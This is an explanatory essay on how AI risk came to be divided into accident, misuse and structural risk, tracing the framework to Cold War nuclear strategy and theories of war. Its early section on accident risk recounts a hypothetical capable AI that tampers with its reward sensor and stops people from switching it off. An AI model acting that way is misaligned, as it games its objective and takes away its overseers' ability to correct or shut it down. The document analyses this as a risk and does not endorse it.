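# Accidents, misuse and structure: how strategic studies shaped a three-part division of AI risk

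## What accident, misuse and structural risk mean

Researchers often sort the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) by how the harm would arise. Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system that behaves in ways nobody intended. The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits someone. Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, as when a fraudster uses a convincing fake recording to trick people out of their passwords. Structural risk is the risk of harm that arises from incentives and interaction among many actors, and that would remain even if any one of them behaved differently. For instance, if AI makes personal data much easier to collect and sell, privacy can erode across a whole economy even though every system works as intended and no single firm is responsible.

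Accident and misuse are the older terms. The term "structural risk" entered the discussion of AI on 11 February 2019, when Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, published *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article by the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. They argued that people who thought only about accidents and misuse would overlook much of what could go wrong and consider too few remedies.

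Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, a research fellow at Georgetown University and an affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI, a research group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He also held a master's degree in international relations from Oxford, according to the profile *Remco Zwetsloot* from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Dafoe directed the Oxford group and had come to AI from the study of war. Before 2016 he taught at Yale, where, according to the Oxford Martin School's profile *Allan Dafoe*, he studied why liberal states seldom fight one another, and reputation and honour as motives for war. He later became director of frontier safety and governance at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind.

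Zwetsloot and Dafoe were writing for policymakers who had only just begun to pay attention to AI. Nearly twenty governments had adopted national AI plans, Canada and France had launched an international panel on AI, the US Congress had set up a commission on AI and national security, and the Pentagon had asked an advisory body to draft ethical principles. Many of these initiatives had a mandate to reduce risk, but the two doubted whether the people running them had a full enough picture of where risk comes from.

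### The division they were answering

Zwetsloot and Dafoe described the split between misuse and accidents as the prevailing approach in the field, common in introductions to AI and in the remarks of scholars and journalists. It was in use by May 2016, when Holden Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why the grant-maker Open Philanthropy would make AI a priority. He wrote of "misuse risks", meaning that authoritarians, terrorists or other power-seekers might get hold of an enormously powerful tool, and of "accident risks", which he traced mainly to systems that pursue the wrong goal.

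"Accident" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. One of Karnofsky's examples involves reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. DeepMind had used this method to train a program to play Atari video games, with the game score as its reward. A much more capable system, free to act outside a game, might find that the surest way to a high reward is to tamper with the sensor that reports it, and then to keep anyone from switching the system off. Nothing would have broken down, but the system would have solved the problem its designers wrote down instead of the one they had in mind. Karnofsky classed this as an accident, along with ordinary failures, and so did most people who used the two-part division.

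His third heading, "other risks", covered harm that comes from the widespread use of AI and cannot be traced to a particular accident or misuse. His example was automation that puts many people out of work and deepens inequality. He said Open Philanthropy was less likely to work on such risks because it expected them to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and be somewhat less neglected. The one-line summary on Open Philanthropy's programme page of the same title omits this third heading and mentions only "intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents".

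So a category for harm caused by neither accident nor malice already existed, but it was a leftover category and a low priority. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article also includes job losses, but groups them with the far more dangerous possibility that AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence and make war between great powers more likely. If that risk belongs in the same category, the category can no longer be set aside as slow and comparatively mild.

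They wrote that misuse risks, one of the two established categories, "entail the possibility that people use AI in an unethical manner". Malicious use is the clearest case but not the only one. They mentioned deepfakes (realistic but synthetic photographs, video or audio), which could be used for political disruption or automated phishing, and small drones that could find their own way to a target and explode. Accident risks, the other established category, involve harm from AI systems "behaving in unintended ways", and the self-driving car was their example as well.

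Each definition had its own community of experts and its own remedies. People who worried about misuse stressed that AI is dual-use, meaning the same technique serves good and bad ends. They discussed whether researchers should submit papers for review before publishing them, and looked to fields such as biotechnology for lessons. People who worried about accidents turned to machine-learning engineers. They wanted systems to be interpretable, so that humans have some insight into how they behave, and robust, so that they do not fail catastrophically in new circumstances.

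### The last step in the chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that analysts of misuse and accidents tended to look only at the last event leading to a harm, when a person misused the technology or a system went wrong. Policy then focuses on that event too. Governments and companies write ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrict obviously dangerous technology, and punish culpable individuals to deter others. These measures may all be worthwhile, but the chain of causes is often much longer, and a policymaker who looks further back will find more places to intervene.

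Structural risk concerns the circumstances in which people make choices, which technology can change without malfunctioning or being abused. The article's historical example is the European railway timetables of 1914, which by some accounts helped to bring on the First World War. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post on which the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone collaborated, uses the more familiar example of fossil fuels. A car's engine works as designed and its driver only wants to get to work, but the emissions still warm the climate.

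### Structure and agency

Zwetsloot and Dafoe took the word "structural" from social scientists' contrast between structure and agency. Structure is the situation people act in, with its opportunities, constraints and incentives, and agency is what particular people choose to do. Sociologists have argued for over a century about which explains more, and scholars of world politics have their own version of the argument, which Alexander Wendt set out in *The agent-structure problem in international relations theory* (1987). Some theorists, he observed, take states as given and treat the international system as a constraint on their choices, while others hold that the system produces the states. Wendt thought both camps had missed that agents and structures produce each other.

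The 2019 article uses little of this theory. It treats "structure" as shorthand for "environment and incentives", which is close to the view that Wendt ascribed to the first camp, in which actors already want things and their situation makes some ways of getting them more rewarding than others. Dafoe gave a plainer account in February 2025, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Technology, he said, "merely opens the door", and military and economic competition pushes people through it. Any group may ignore a new technology at first, but once a rival adopts it and gains an advantage, the others have to adopt it too or lose resources to the rival.

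Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a rough test for separating structure from agency, which is to ask how much the risk would have fallen if one person had behaved differently. In a case of misuse, that person is naturally the wrongdoer, and the harm probably would not have happened if he had had different motives or incentives, or no access to the tool. In an accident it is the engineer, who might have been more patient, competent or cautious. In both cases, a change in one agent's conduct could have significantly reduced the chance of harm. The structural perspective starts from the assumption that in many situations the level of risk "would basically be ..." by a change in one agent's behaviour.

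Job losses are an example. Suppose AI makes software cheaper than staff for a wide range of office tasks, and one employer decides to keep everybody on. Unemployment across the country hardly changes because other employers go on replacing people, and competitors may undercut the firm that kept its staff. Persuading a second employer would not do much more. A rule that bound all employers at once might, so a structural risk is not necessarily inevitable. The test for structural risk varies one actor's behaviour and holds everybody else's fixed. Where it shows that single changes are futile, the remedy is to change many people's behaviour together, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe called "often the most, and sometimes the only, effective policy direction".

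The test is a matter of degree. It is qualified by the phrases "in many situations" and "basically", and it sets no threshold at which a risk becomes structural. It also depends on who counts as one agent. A legislature that passes a law for all employers is, in a sense, a single agent that greatly reduces the risk by acting differently. The accompanying discussion of remedies partly addresses this problem. Inside a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the incentives for everyone, and the usual obstacle is that regulators lack money and competence. Between countries, there is no higher authority to do this. The test therefore identifies structural risk most clearly in international politics, the subject both men had studied.

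Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article uses an avalanche as an illustration, suggesting that it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* explains the practical reasoning. Many people on the mountain could start the slide, and anyone trying to prevent it by watching the hikers has to stop every one of them, which is probably very hard. Dealing with the steepness of the trails might be more effective, whoever is walking there.

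### Two directions of influence

The argument is that AI can change the environment in which people make decisions, and that this environment can also change their decisions about AI.

AI may change its surroundings in ways that put even competent and well-meaning decision-makers under pressure to do something costly or dangerous. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave most space to military cases, nuclear deterrence and cyber operations, but they found the same pattern in ordinary economic life. If AI rewards size, big companies will pull away from small ones and markets will drift towards monopoly. If it makes machines more attractive than workers, employers will buy machines. None of these cases requires an AI system to fail or anybody to abuse one. However, these were conditional claims about what AI might do, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe said the plausibility of their nuclear example remained to be seen.

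They also listed questions to ask about any new technology. Does it blur the line between defensive and offensive action, so that a state acting out of fear looks aggressive? Could its dangerous uses spread easily? Does it add to uncertainty or misunderstanding? Does it allow private gain that harms the public, or force a choice between a system's safety and its performance? Does it make a competition look winner-take-all? These questions aren't specific to AI and could also be asked about the aeroplane.

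The other half concerns how existing institutions and rivalries affect the way people build and use AI. It covers some harms that seemed to belong to the accident and misuse perspectives. The main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed faulty technology, but the authors traced the crash to commercial and career pressure on the engineers. A harm can therefore have structural causes even when its immediate cause looks like an accident.

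Most of the article's closing advice follows from the importance of incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers, biotechnology experts and ethicists already involved. Many social scientists and historians study how climate change, segregation or war can come about without anyone necessarily wanting it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also called for more work on shared norms and institutions, which require a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring those lines and political means of punishing whoever crosses them. Even then, success is not guaranteed. As evidence that states can sometimes manage it, they cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

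### A perspective or a category

Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked analysts to "complement" their work on misuse and accidents with "a structural perspective". Worded this way, the three terms name perspectives, and all three may be useful for the same event. After a car crash, an investigator can ask what the software did, whether anybody behaved unethically, and why a sensible engineer would have taken the risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats this as the primary meaning of the three-part division and warns against reading it as a fixed list of risks.

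The article is less consistent than that. It opens with "other kinds of risk" that do not fit neatly into the existing division, and closes with a paragraph about "structural risks" in the plural, as if they could be counted. Later writers have often preferred to use "structural risk" as a noun. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, set out to explain the "structural risk dynamics" of AI, and some later lists by laboratories and researchers include structural risks as a category alongside accidents and misuse, sometimes with a fourth.

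## Deliberate attack, accidental war and inadvertent war in nuclear strategy

Long before researchers divided AI risk into accidents and misuse, strategists classified the ways a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union could begin. These distinctions mattered in practice because a measure that discourages a planned attack may do nothing about a false alarm, and some measures against one danger make another worse. In the late 1950s, strategists focused mostly on planned attacks.

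### Deliberate attack

Many Western commentators in the 1950s thought the danger of a deliberate nuclear attack had almost gone, because both sides had nuclear weapons and an attacker would presumably perish along with his victim. Albert Wohlstetter disagreed in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), an essay that *Foreign Affairs* published the following January. Wohlstetter was an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that worked largely for the US Air Force. He thought his contemporaries were wrong to compare the number of bombs on each side, because the ability to strike back after an attack is what deters it. Strategists call this ability a second-strike capability, and a large force may lack it if the enemy can destroy that force on the ground.

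Wohlstetter took an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, each with its own missile, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only a madman would attack. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the Americans spread the bombers over ten sites in very strong shelters, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving the attack aimed at it.

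A retaliatory weapon has to clear six hurdles. Its owner must be able to run it in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms. It must survive the enemy's attack. Somebody must then decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapon must have enough fuel to reach enemy territory, get past the fighters and anti-aircraft missiles there, and destroy its target despite shelters and evacuation. A weapon that does well at one hurdle often does badly at another. The Polaris submarine, then still in development, would be hard to find and therefore likely to survive, but it would be hard to reach with an order, and its small warheads would do little against people in good shelters.

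Spending alone did not make a bomber force secure. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a Soviet missile costing perhaps sixteen million could destroy an unprotected squadron. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the cost ratio at ten to one or better in the attacker's favour.

He argued that Soviet leaders, even if they did not want a war, would compare the risk of attacking with the risk of not attacking, which could be large. They might be facing defeat in a smaller war, a revolt in Eastern Europe that threatened to spread to Russia, or what looked like preparations for an American attack. The Soviet Union had lost more than twenty million people in the Second World War and had recovered. If good planning could keep losses well below that, striking first might look safer. He compared a situation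 in which each side could wipe out the other's forces by firing first to a gun duel in a Western, where the man who waits will probably be killed.

Much of this depended on guesses about future weapons, which Wohlstetter called wildly uncertain. The Soviet missile force grew far more slowly than American analysts feared, and by late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. But the argument about survival does not depend on that forecast, and the American government went on to spend heavily on submarines and underground silos.

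### Kahn's lists

Herman Kahn, who had also worked at RAND before he helped to found the Hudson Institute, a think tank, thought that his colleagues had concentrated far too much on deliberate attack. In *A Paradigm for the 1965-1975 Strategic Debate*, a report he edited for the Pentagon, Kahn (1963) reported that American analysts ranked an inadvertent war during a very tense crisis as the most likely way for a nuclear war to start. They ranked a calculated Soviet strike out of a normal situation fifth of six, yet about 90 per cent of professional attention in the 1950s had gone to it. The ranking came from "more or less formal polls" among specialists, some of which Kahn had helped to run, so it is evidence of what they believed, not of how likely each kind of war was.

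Kahn published more than one list of his own. In *The Arms Race and Its Hazards*, an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Kahn (1960) named five ways in which war could start, roughly in his order of probability:

- accidental war, through false alarms, unauthorised behaviour, mechanical or human error, or a "self-fulfilling prophecy";
- the "rationality of irrationality", in which each side commits itself to standing firm so that the other will back down, and neither does;
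- calculation, in which a government decides that war is the least bad of its choices;
- escalation, in which a crisis or a limited war grows;
- catalytic war, in which a third country draws the two great powers in.

Calculated attack is the closest to Wohlstetter's subject. Kahn supposed that the American bomber force had fifty home bases and that the Soviet Union had secretly built three hundred missiles, enough to aim six at each base. If each missile had a one in two chance of working, each base would have a one in sixty-four chance of surviving. Kahn thought the odds were better than even that no base would survive. His assumptions give about 45 per cent, but his conclusion hardly changes, because the most likely outcomes are that no base survives or that one does. He added that nobody could predict such an attack so exactly. The danger was that the calculation looked easy, and a cautious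 planner might trust it.

Catalytic war may be the least familiar type. In the usual version, an ambitious country tricks the two strongest powers into destroying each other. Kahn found this implausible because the plotter would run an enormous risk. He worried more about a desperate country, for instance an India that was losing a war with China and thought only American intervention could save it.

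He put accidents first on the list, though he called them improbable, because he believed the other causes were even less probable. He wrote that nobody could estimate the chance realistically, but that it would be hard to convince him it was above one in ten a year. He considered even one in a hundred a year unsatisfactory, since the situation could not go on indefinitely. At a steady one in a hundred a year, the chance of at least one such war in fifty years is almost 40 per cent.

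Kahn warned that his categories overlapped and left things out, and he later changed them. According to *Herman Kahn*, John Wohlstetter's (2010) compendium of extracts from Kahn's books, *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962) lists inadvertent war, war as a result of miscalculation, calculated war and catalytic war. The compendium explains inadvertent war as "accident" and miscalculation as misinterpretation. So between 1960 and 1962 Kahn changed his heading for accidents from "accidental" to "inadvertent" and dropped commitment strategies and escalation as separate headings.

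### An accident and a decision

Thomas Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) begins with novels about accidental war. Schelling, a Harvard economist who had spent time at RAND, complained that novelists had worked out how such a war might happen more fully than analysts had. He admired Peter Bryant's *Red Alert*, in which an American general gets around every safeguard and sends his bombers to attack Russia. The ending interested him most, where the two governments bargain at the last minute. If a mishap can lead to war but need not, something besides luck ought to affect whether it does.

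Schelling argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." When a meteor appears on a radar screen or a bomb goes off unexpectedly, a commander has to judge whether an attack has begun and whether to fire. His choice depends on what he thinks will happen if he waits. If waiting an hour would do no harm, he can wait for better evidence. If the side that fires first has an enormous advantage, he is under strong pressure to fire before he knows whether he is being attacked, and he has to assume that his opponent is under the same pressure. Schelling analysed this mutual fear in his other work.

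Accidental war was therefore a problem for deterrence too, and a harder one than planned attack. Someone planning an attack in calm times compares war with peace, but a frightened leader in a crisis compares starting a war with suffering the much worse one he thinks is about to be started against him. He will be deterred only if starting a war looks bad even as insurance against that attack. America's ability to strike first does not help deter him, and may do harm, because it is what he fears.

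This led Schelling to distinguish systems prone to accidents from systems prone to accidental war. Critics said that keeping bombers in the air day and night would cause more accidents than keeping them on the ground, and Schelling was willing to suppose that they were right. But bombers in the air are hard to destroy by surprise, so their commanders have less reason to act on a doubtful radar signal. Russian commanders know this, so they have less reason to fear an American panic. There could therefore be more accidents but a smaller risk that any of them would lead to war.

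The same reasoning made him doubt the value of relying on warning. A force that can launch within fifteen minutes may deter a planned attack very well, but when the alarm sounds, its commander must either launch and perhaps start a war by mistake, or wait and perhaps lose everything. Hardened silos, mobile missiles or submarines allow the commander to wait for a while despite the uncertainty, and perhaps use the time to find out what had happened.

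An incident the following year fits this account. A 1962 critique of deterrence in the *New Left Review* opened with a *New York Times* report about 24 November 1961, during the Berlin crisis. An electronic system at the centre of the North American warning network failed completely, and for four minutes the US Strategic Air Command thought the country might be under attack. Crews rushed aircraft loaded with hydrogen bombs on to runways around the world. No war followed because the commander had some time to think, suspected a fault in the signals and did not alert the President, who alone could order a missile launch. This is only one case, and the account came from the Strategic Air Command itself.

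Schelling's claim has a limit, because the safeguard it describes exists only as long as governments leave people the time and authority to use it. Kahn had imagined, for example, a "Doomsday Machine" that would destroy the world automatically if an enemy did something its builders had forbidden. After a government chose to build it and switched it on, nobody would need to decide anything more, and a sensor fault could be enough to trigger it. Kahn thought neither superpower was likely to build one.

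Kahn had also described how precautions could produce a crisis. One side gets an ambiguous warning and takes a precaution, such as sending bombers part of the way to their targets. The other side sees this as aggression and takes its own precautions, which seem to confirm the first side's suspicion. Each step may be sensible, and no equipment has to fail after the first alarm. Twenty years later Paul Bracken, a specialist on nuclear command systems, thought electronics had made the problem worse. According to The New York Review of Books, he thought the greatest change in nuclear forces in two decades was the close linking of warning to response, which meant that each side's systems could react to the other's and produce a mutually reinforcing alert. Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), and Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), explained why complicated, tightly linked organisations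 keep having accidents despite their safeguards. Sagan used evidence from American nuclear forces.

### Inadvertent escalation

Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined how nuclear war could start without a false alarm. *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) considers a conventional war between countries that have nuclear weapons. Each side's generals try to win by conventional means, but their operations damage or endanger the other side's nuclear forces. The side under attack cannot easily tell whether this is a by-product of the fighting or the start of a nuclear attack. It may conclude that it will soon lose its ability to retaliate, and use its nuclear weapons while it still has them.

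His main cases came from the war in Europe that NATO and the Soviet Union were both preparing for. NATO's air forces would need to destroy radars and anti-aircraft missiles to operate. The same radars helped protect the Soviet Union against nuclear bombers, so losing them would leave gaps in that defence. In the far north, American submarines would hunt Soviet submarines to protect the shipping routes across the Atlantic. Some of the Soviet submarines in those waters carried the nuclear missiles the Soviet Union relied on for retaliation, and if one were sunk, its crew could not report who had sunk it or why.

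In Posen's scenarios, everyone may be doing their job well, so better radars and more reliable officers would not remove the danger, and a perfectly disciplined air force might create it faster. The northern case was not purely inadvertent, however. In 1986 the US Navy's chief publicly included Soviet missile submarines among the targets of its wartime strategy, so some of the threat Posen described was a matter of policy. His argument is strongest where planners had not noticed the effect on the other side's nuclear forces, as could easily happen with the air campaign. It also concerns a war that has already started, in which the inadvertent step is from conventional fighting to nuclear use.

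### George and the unwanted war

Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, used "inadvertent war" for the outbreak of war itself. In *Avoiding War* (1991), which he edited, the term means a war that neither side wanted or expected when the crisis began, but that leaders authorise as the crisis goes on. Authorisation separates it from accidental war, which starts without a proper order or because somebody mistakes a fault for an attack.

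George thought that inadvertent wars came from a conflict between a government's two sensible aims in a crisis, protecting its interests and avoiding steps that set off escalation. *Inadvertent War* (Scheideler, 2013), a student essay on George's theory, sets out his requirements for managing this conflict. Leaders should limit their demands and the means they use to pursue them. They should keep control of alerts, deployments and the timing of military moves, and fit those moves to their diplomacy. They should slow things down when necessary, so that each side has time to read the other's signals, and leave the opponent a way out. The standard example of limited means is President Kennedy's decision in 1962 to impose a naval blockade on Cuba rather than bomb the missile sites.

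The war of June 1967 between Israel and its Arab neighbours is an example of inadvertent war in George's sense. In Scheideler's account, which follows Janice Stein's chapter in George's book, Syria was in conflict with Israel and publicly mocked President Nasser of Egypt for not helping. The Soviet Union falsely told Egypt that Israel meant to attack Syria. Nasser asked for some of the United Nations troops on the border to leave, and the UN Secretary-General made him choose immediately and irreversibly, when a pause might have calmed matters. All the troops left, and Egyptian forces moved into Sinai. Israel called up its reserves while trying to reassure Egypt that its aims were limited. Nasser escalated further, and Israel attacked.

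The Israeli government's attack involved no malfunctioning machine or disobedient officer. It was as deliberate as any in Wohlstetter's scenarios, and it counts as "inadvertent" only because neither government had been seeking a war when the crisis started. Historians can dispute that, since it depends on what leaders privately wanted. The First World War is harder to classify because some German leaders did want a war, though a smaller one, and Scheideler concedes that the example fits only partly. He also concludes that inadvertent wars are rare. George's category may still describe a real danger.

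### Why writers blur the two terms

An accidental war is caused by a failure, such as a faulty radar, a technician's mistake or an officer disobeying orders. An inadvertent war starts without any such failure, through choices that seemed reasonable to the people who made them.

Writers often ignore this difference. Schelling used "accidental war" through most of his essay and "inadvertent war" when he came to the choice between warning systems and survivable forces, with no sign that he meant anything different. Kahn's "accidental" category of 1960 included the chain of misread precautions, which George would probably have called inadvertent, and his "inadvertent" category of 1962 covered accidents. In a passage from the 1962 book, reproduced in the Hudson Institute's *Some Problems in the Near Future*, he expected the danger of inadvertent war to grow as nuclear weapons spread, partly because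 there would be more of them, which is mainly a point about accidents. The critics in the *New Left Review* put human error, mechanical failure and political misunderstanding under "Accidental War", although they thought fallible judgment more dangerous than defective weapons.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia who wrote on arms control, used a wider definition than George's. He called wars inadvertent if the states could have avoided them without sacrificing their core values. This would include a war that one side intended from the beginning, provided that better policies could have prevented it on acceptable terms. The definition is useful for deciding which arms agreements are worth having, but less useful for explaining how a particular war began, because almost any war might qualify if one defined the participants' core values narrowly enough.

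False alarms cause some of the confusion. A president who orders a launch because of a faulty radar has deliberately authorised a war, but it makes sense to call the war accidental, because repairing the radar would have prevented it. Schelling was right, though, that the fault is only part of the explanation. The other part is the pressure to fire quickly, which also appears in wars where the radar works.

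Keeping these terms apart matters when estimating the risk of nuclear war. Daniel Frei, a Swiss political scientist, studied unintentional nuclear war in the early 1980s with a United Nations research institute. According to The New York Review of Books, he found that the chance of an unauthorised nuclear war was "practically zero", but that one could still start unintentionally, through escalation from a conventional war or through misjudgment and misunderstanding. A reader who treated all of these as "accidental war" could wrongly conclude that the chance of any unintentional nuclear war was practically zero.

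### Matching remedies to causes

Strategists recommended remedies for each of these causes. To deter a planned attack, Wohlstetter wanted retaliatory forces that could survive it. To guard against mechanical failure and disobedience, the American air force used the "fail-safe" procedure, in which bombers fly towards their targets on warning and turn back unless ordered to continue. Wohlstetter pointed out that a missile cannot turn back, so firing one requires much better evidence of an attack. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks to stop crews or thieves from detonating them without the code.

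False alarms and misread precautions call for communication. Schelling proposed that a government should be able to tell its opponent at once that an accident had happened, and ask it to wait until the facts were clear. He thought observers on the spot might help, so long as they did not also help the enemy to find targets. He noticed that once both sides had gone on full alert, neither would want to relax first, so they would need a way of standing down together. In June 1963, after the Cuban crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. It can correct a misunderstanding between two governments that both want peace, but it can do little about a government that has decided to attack.

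The remedies can also work against each other. Kahn warned that many ways of reducing accidents might make other kinds of war more likely. Spreading weapons over many sites and vehicles helps them survive, but Wohlstetter expected the looser central control to lead to more accidents. Many people wanted disarmament because they feared accidents, but Schelling replied that a very small force might be so vulnerable that its owner would have to fire in haste. According to John Wohlstetter, Kahn found that most people preferred a force safe from accidents but open to a clever attack over an invulnerable force with a one per cent risk of accidental war.

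Survivable nuclear forces come closest to serving several purposes at once, because they discourage a planned attack and let a worried commander wait. They would not remove the danger Posen describes unless they also stayed out of reach of conventional operations. The remedy for that danger lies in the war plans, and civilian leaders have to ask which of their own side's operations would look like an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces.

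| How the war begins | Main remedies |
|---|---|
| One side plans an attack | Deterrence by forces that can survive and retaliate |
| A weapon malfunctions or someone acts without orders | Coded locks, fail-safe procedures, reliable command systems |
| A false alarm looks like an attack | Survivable forces that need not fire at once, better warning, a hotline |
| A crisis escalates although neither side wanted war | Limited aims and means, political control of military moves, pauses, a way out for the opponent |
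| Conventional operations threaten nuclear forces | Restraint in war plans, nuclear forces kept away from the fighting |
| A third country draws in the great powers | Slow-reacting forces, limits on the spread of nuclear weapons |

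## Structural explanations of war

Posen's air commanders and the governments of 1967 could defend each of their choices, yet those choices led towards war. Some scholars conclude that the situation causes such wars more than the people do. A few American theorists turned this idea into precise arguments between the 1950s and the 1990s, and historians have tested it mainly on the outbreak of the First World War.

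### Waltz and the absence of a world authority

In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz sorted explanations of war into three levels, according to where they place the main cause. Augustine and Spinoza blamed war on human pride, passion or folly. Others looked to the internal make-up of states. Woodrow Wilson expected democracies to be more peaceful than autocracies, and Marxists blamed capitalism. Rousseau looked to the relations between states. No authority stands above them, so each has to protect itself and decide for itself when to fight.

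Political scientists use "anarchy" to mean the lack of a ruler, not general disorder. Rousseau illustrated it with a hunting party. If all the hunters keep their places, they will catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter who prefers venison may still leave because he suspects that someone else is about to. When no one can make the hunters keep their word, mistrust is enough to ruin the hunt, even if none of them is greedy or stupid.

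Waltz wrote that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". He meant that anarchy, the absence of a world government, is a permissive cause, a standing condition that allows wars to happen. Anarchy alone cannot explain why a particular war starts, since it was present both in 1913, when Europe's great powers were at peace with one another, and in 1914, when they went to war. The immediate causes are the actions of particular leaders and governments, and an account of any one war has to include them. Waltz therefore thought that all three levels were necessary.

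A condition that never changes cannot explain why some periods are more dangerous than others. The theorists who followed Waltz looked for conditions that do change, such as weapons, geography and the balance of power.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling supplied the simplest model in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of his best-known book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960. A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be content for the burglar to leave. But each might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

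Suppose, for example, that two nuclear powers each value peace at 0 and consider every kind of war worse than peace, though some kinds much worse than others.

| | The enemy waits | The enemy strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **We wait** | 0 | −100 |
| **We strike** | −40 | −70 |

Each government has to decide without knowing what the other will do. Let *p* be the probability that the enemy strikes. A government that waits loses nothing if the enemy waits and 100 if the enemy strikes, an expected loss of 100*p*. A government that strikes loses 40 if the enemy was going to wait and 70 if the enemy was going to strike, an expected loss of 40 + 30*p*. Striking is the better choice when 100*p* > 40 + 30*p*, which means *p* is greater than 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

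In a footnote, Schelling expressed the same rule as a comparison of two mistakes. A government that strikes an enemy who would have waited gives up peace and loses 40. A government that waits for an enemy who strikes ends up with −100 when it could have had −70 by striking, so it loses 30. It should strike only if the odds of an attack are greater than 40 to 30.

Now suppose that new, more accurate missiles allow a first strike to destroy more of the enemy's weapons on the ground. Retaliation would be weaker, so the loss from striking a waiting enemy falls from 40 to 10. The odds of an enemy attack that justify striking first fall to 10 to 30, a chance of one in four. Both governments still prefer peace to any war, and neither has become more hostile or less competent, but each now has reason to attack on a suspicion that would not have justified an attack before.

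The change also affects the false alarms that Schelling worried about in his essay on accidental war. An officer might judge from a doubtful radar signal that there is a 40 per cent chance of an attack under way. If a mistaken first strike would mean a loss of 40, he should wait. If the loss would be 10, he should launch, even though the radar is just as reliable.

Schelling also asked whether a small suspicion could grow into a large one as each side noticed the other's fear and became more afraid itself. He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or error, and assumed that both sides knew these chances. He valued peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, simultaneous attack at 0 and being taken by surprise at −0.5, so a side would do better to attack if the other was more than 50 per cent likely to attack. If each side had a 20 per cent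 chance of attacking wrongly, both would wait, and their worries about each other's worries would not add to the danger. If one side's chance was 80 per cent, the other would strike in self-defence, and the first would foresee this and strike as well.

So he did not find the spiral he was looking for. Between rational players, the risk of war either stays at its original level or jumps to certainty. In the example above, suppose one power has a 30 per cent chance of attacking by mistake and the other has none. The chance of war is 30 per cent if a first strike costs 40, but war is certain if it costs 10.

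Schelling did find a spiral when he added warning systems. A system can mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull, and for a given budget, guarding better against one error makes the other more likely. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will sensibly ask for less evidence before it responds. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so the other government has more to fear and asks for less evidence too. Depending on the quality of the systems, the process may stabilize or keep escalating. Even if it stabilizes, both sides are worse off than if they had agreed to require more evidence before responding.

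Such an agreement is hard to make because the important settings are rules about how long to wait and what to believe, which outsiders cannot inspect. Schelling suggested working on the weapons and equipment instead. A government may gain from visibly reducing its ability to surprise its enemy, or even from paying for the enemy's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the safe. If one of them cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

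### Jervis's four worlds

Schelling's model concerns a crisis already under way. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked how the same kind of fear works in peacetime, over years of building armies and choosing allies. The security dilemma is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on his windows without alarming his neighbours, but the navy Britain needed before 1914 to protect its shipping could also seize German colonies and stop German trade, whatever the British government intended.

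Jervis asked why states have not all been destroyed, given that anarchy is always present. He argued that the security dilemma varies in severity, depending mainly on the offence-defence balance and on whether other states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to destroy an enemy's army and take its land compared with defending one's own.

The offence-defence balance covers two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar an opponent spends on forces that could attack it. If less, arms races tend to die down, because each response can be smaller than the increase that provoked it. The second is whether it is better to strike first with existing forces or to absorb an attack. The advantage of striking first mainly affects crises, and it fell from 40 to 10 in the example above.

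The ability to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones also matters. A fortress, for example, cannot be used to invade a neighbour. If useful weapons of this kind exist, a state that only wants to keep what it has can buy them, and its neighbours can see that it has done so. Jervis combined this variable with whether offence or defence has the advantage to describe four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
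|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | A security dilemma, but a milder one |
| **They can be told apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and peaceful states get some warning | Doubly stable |

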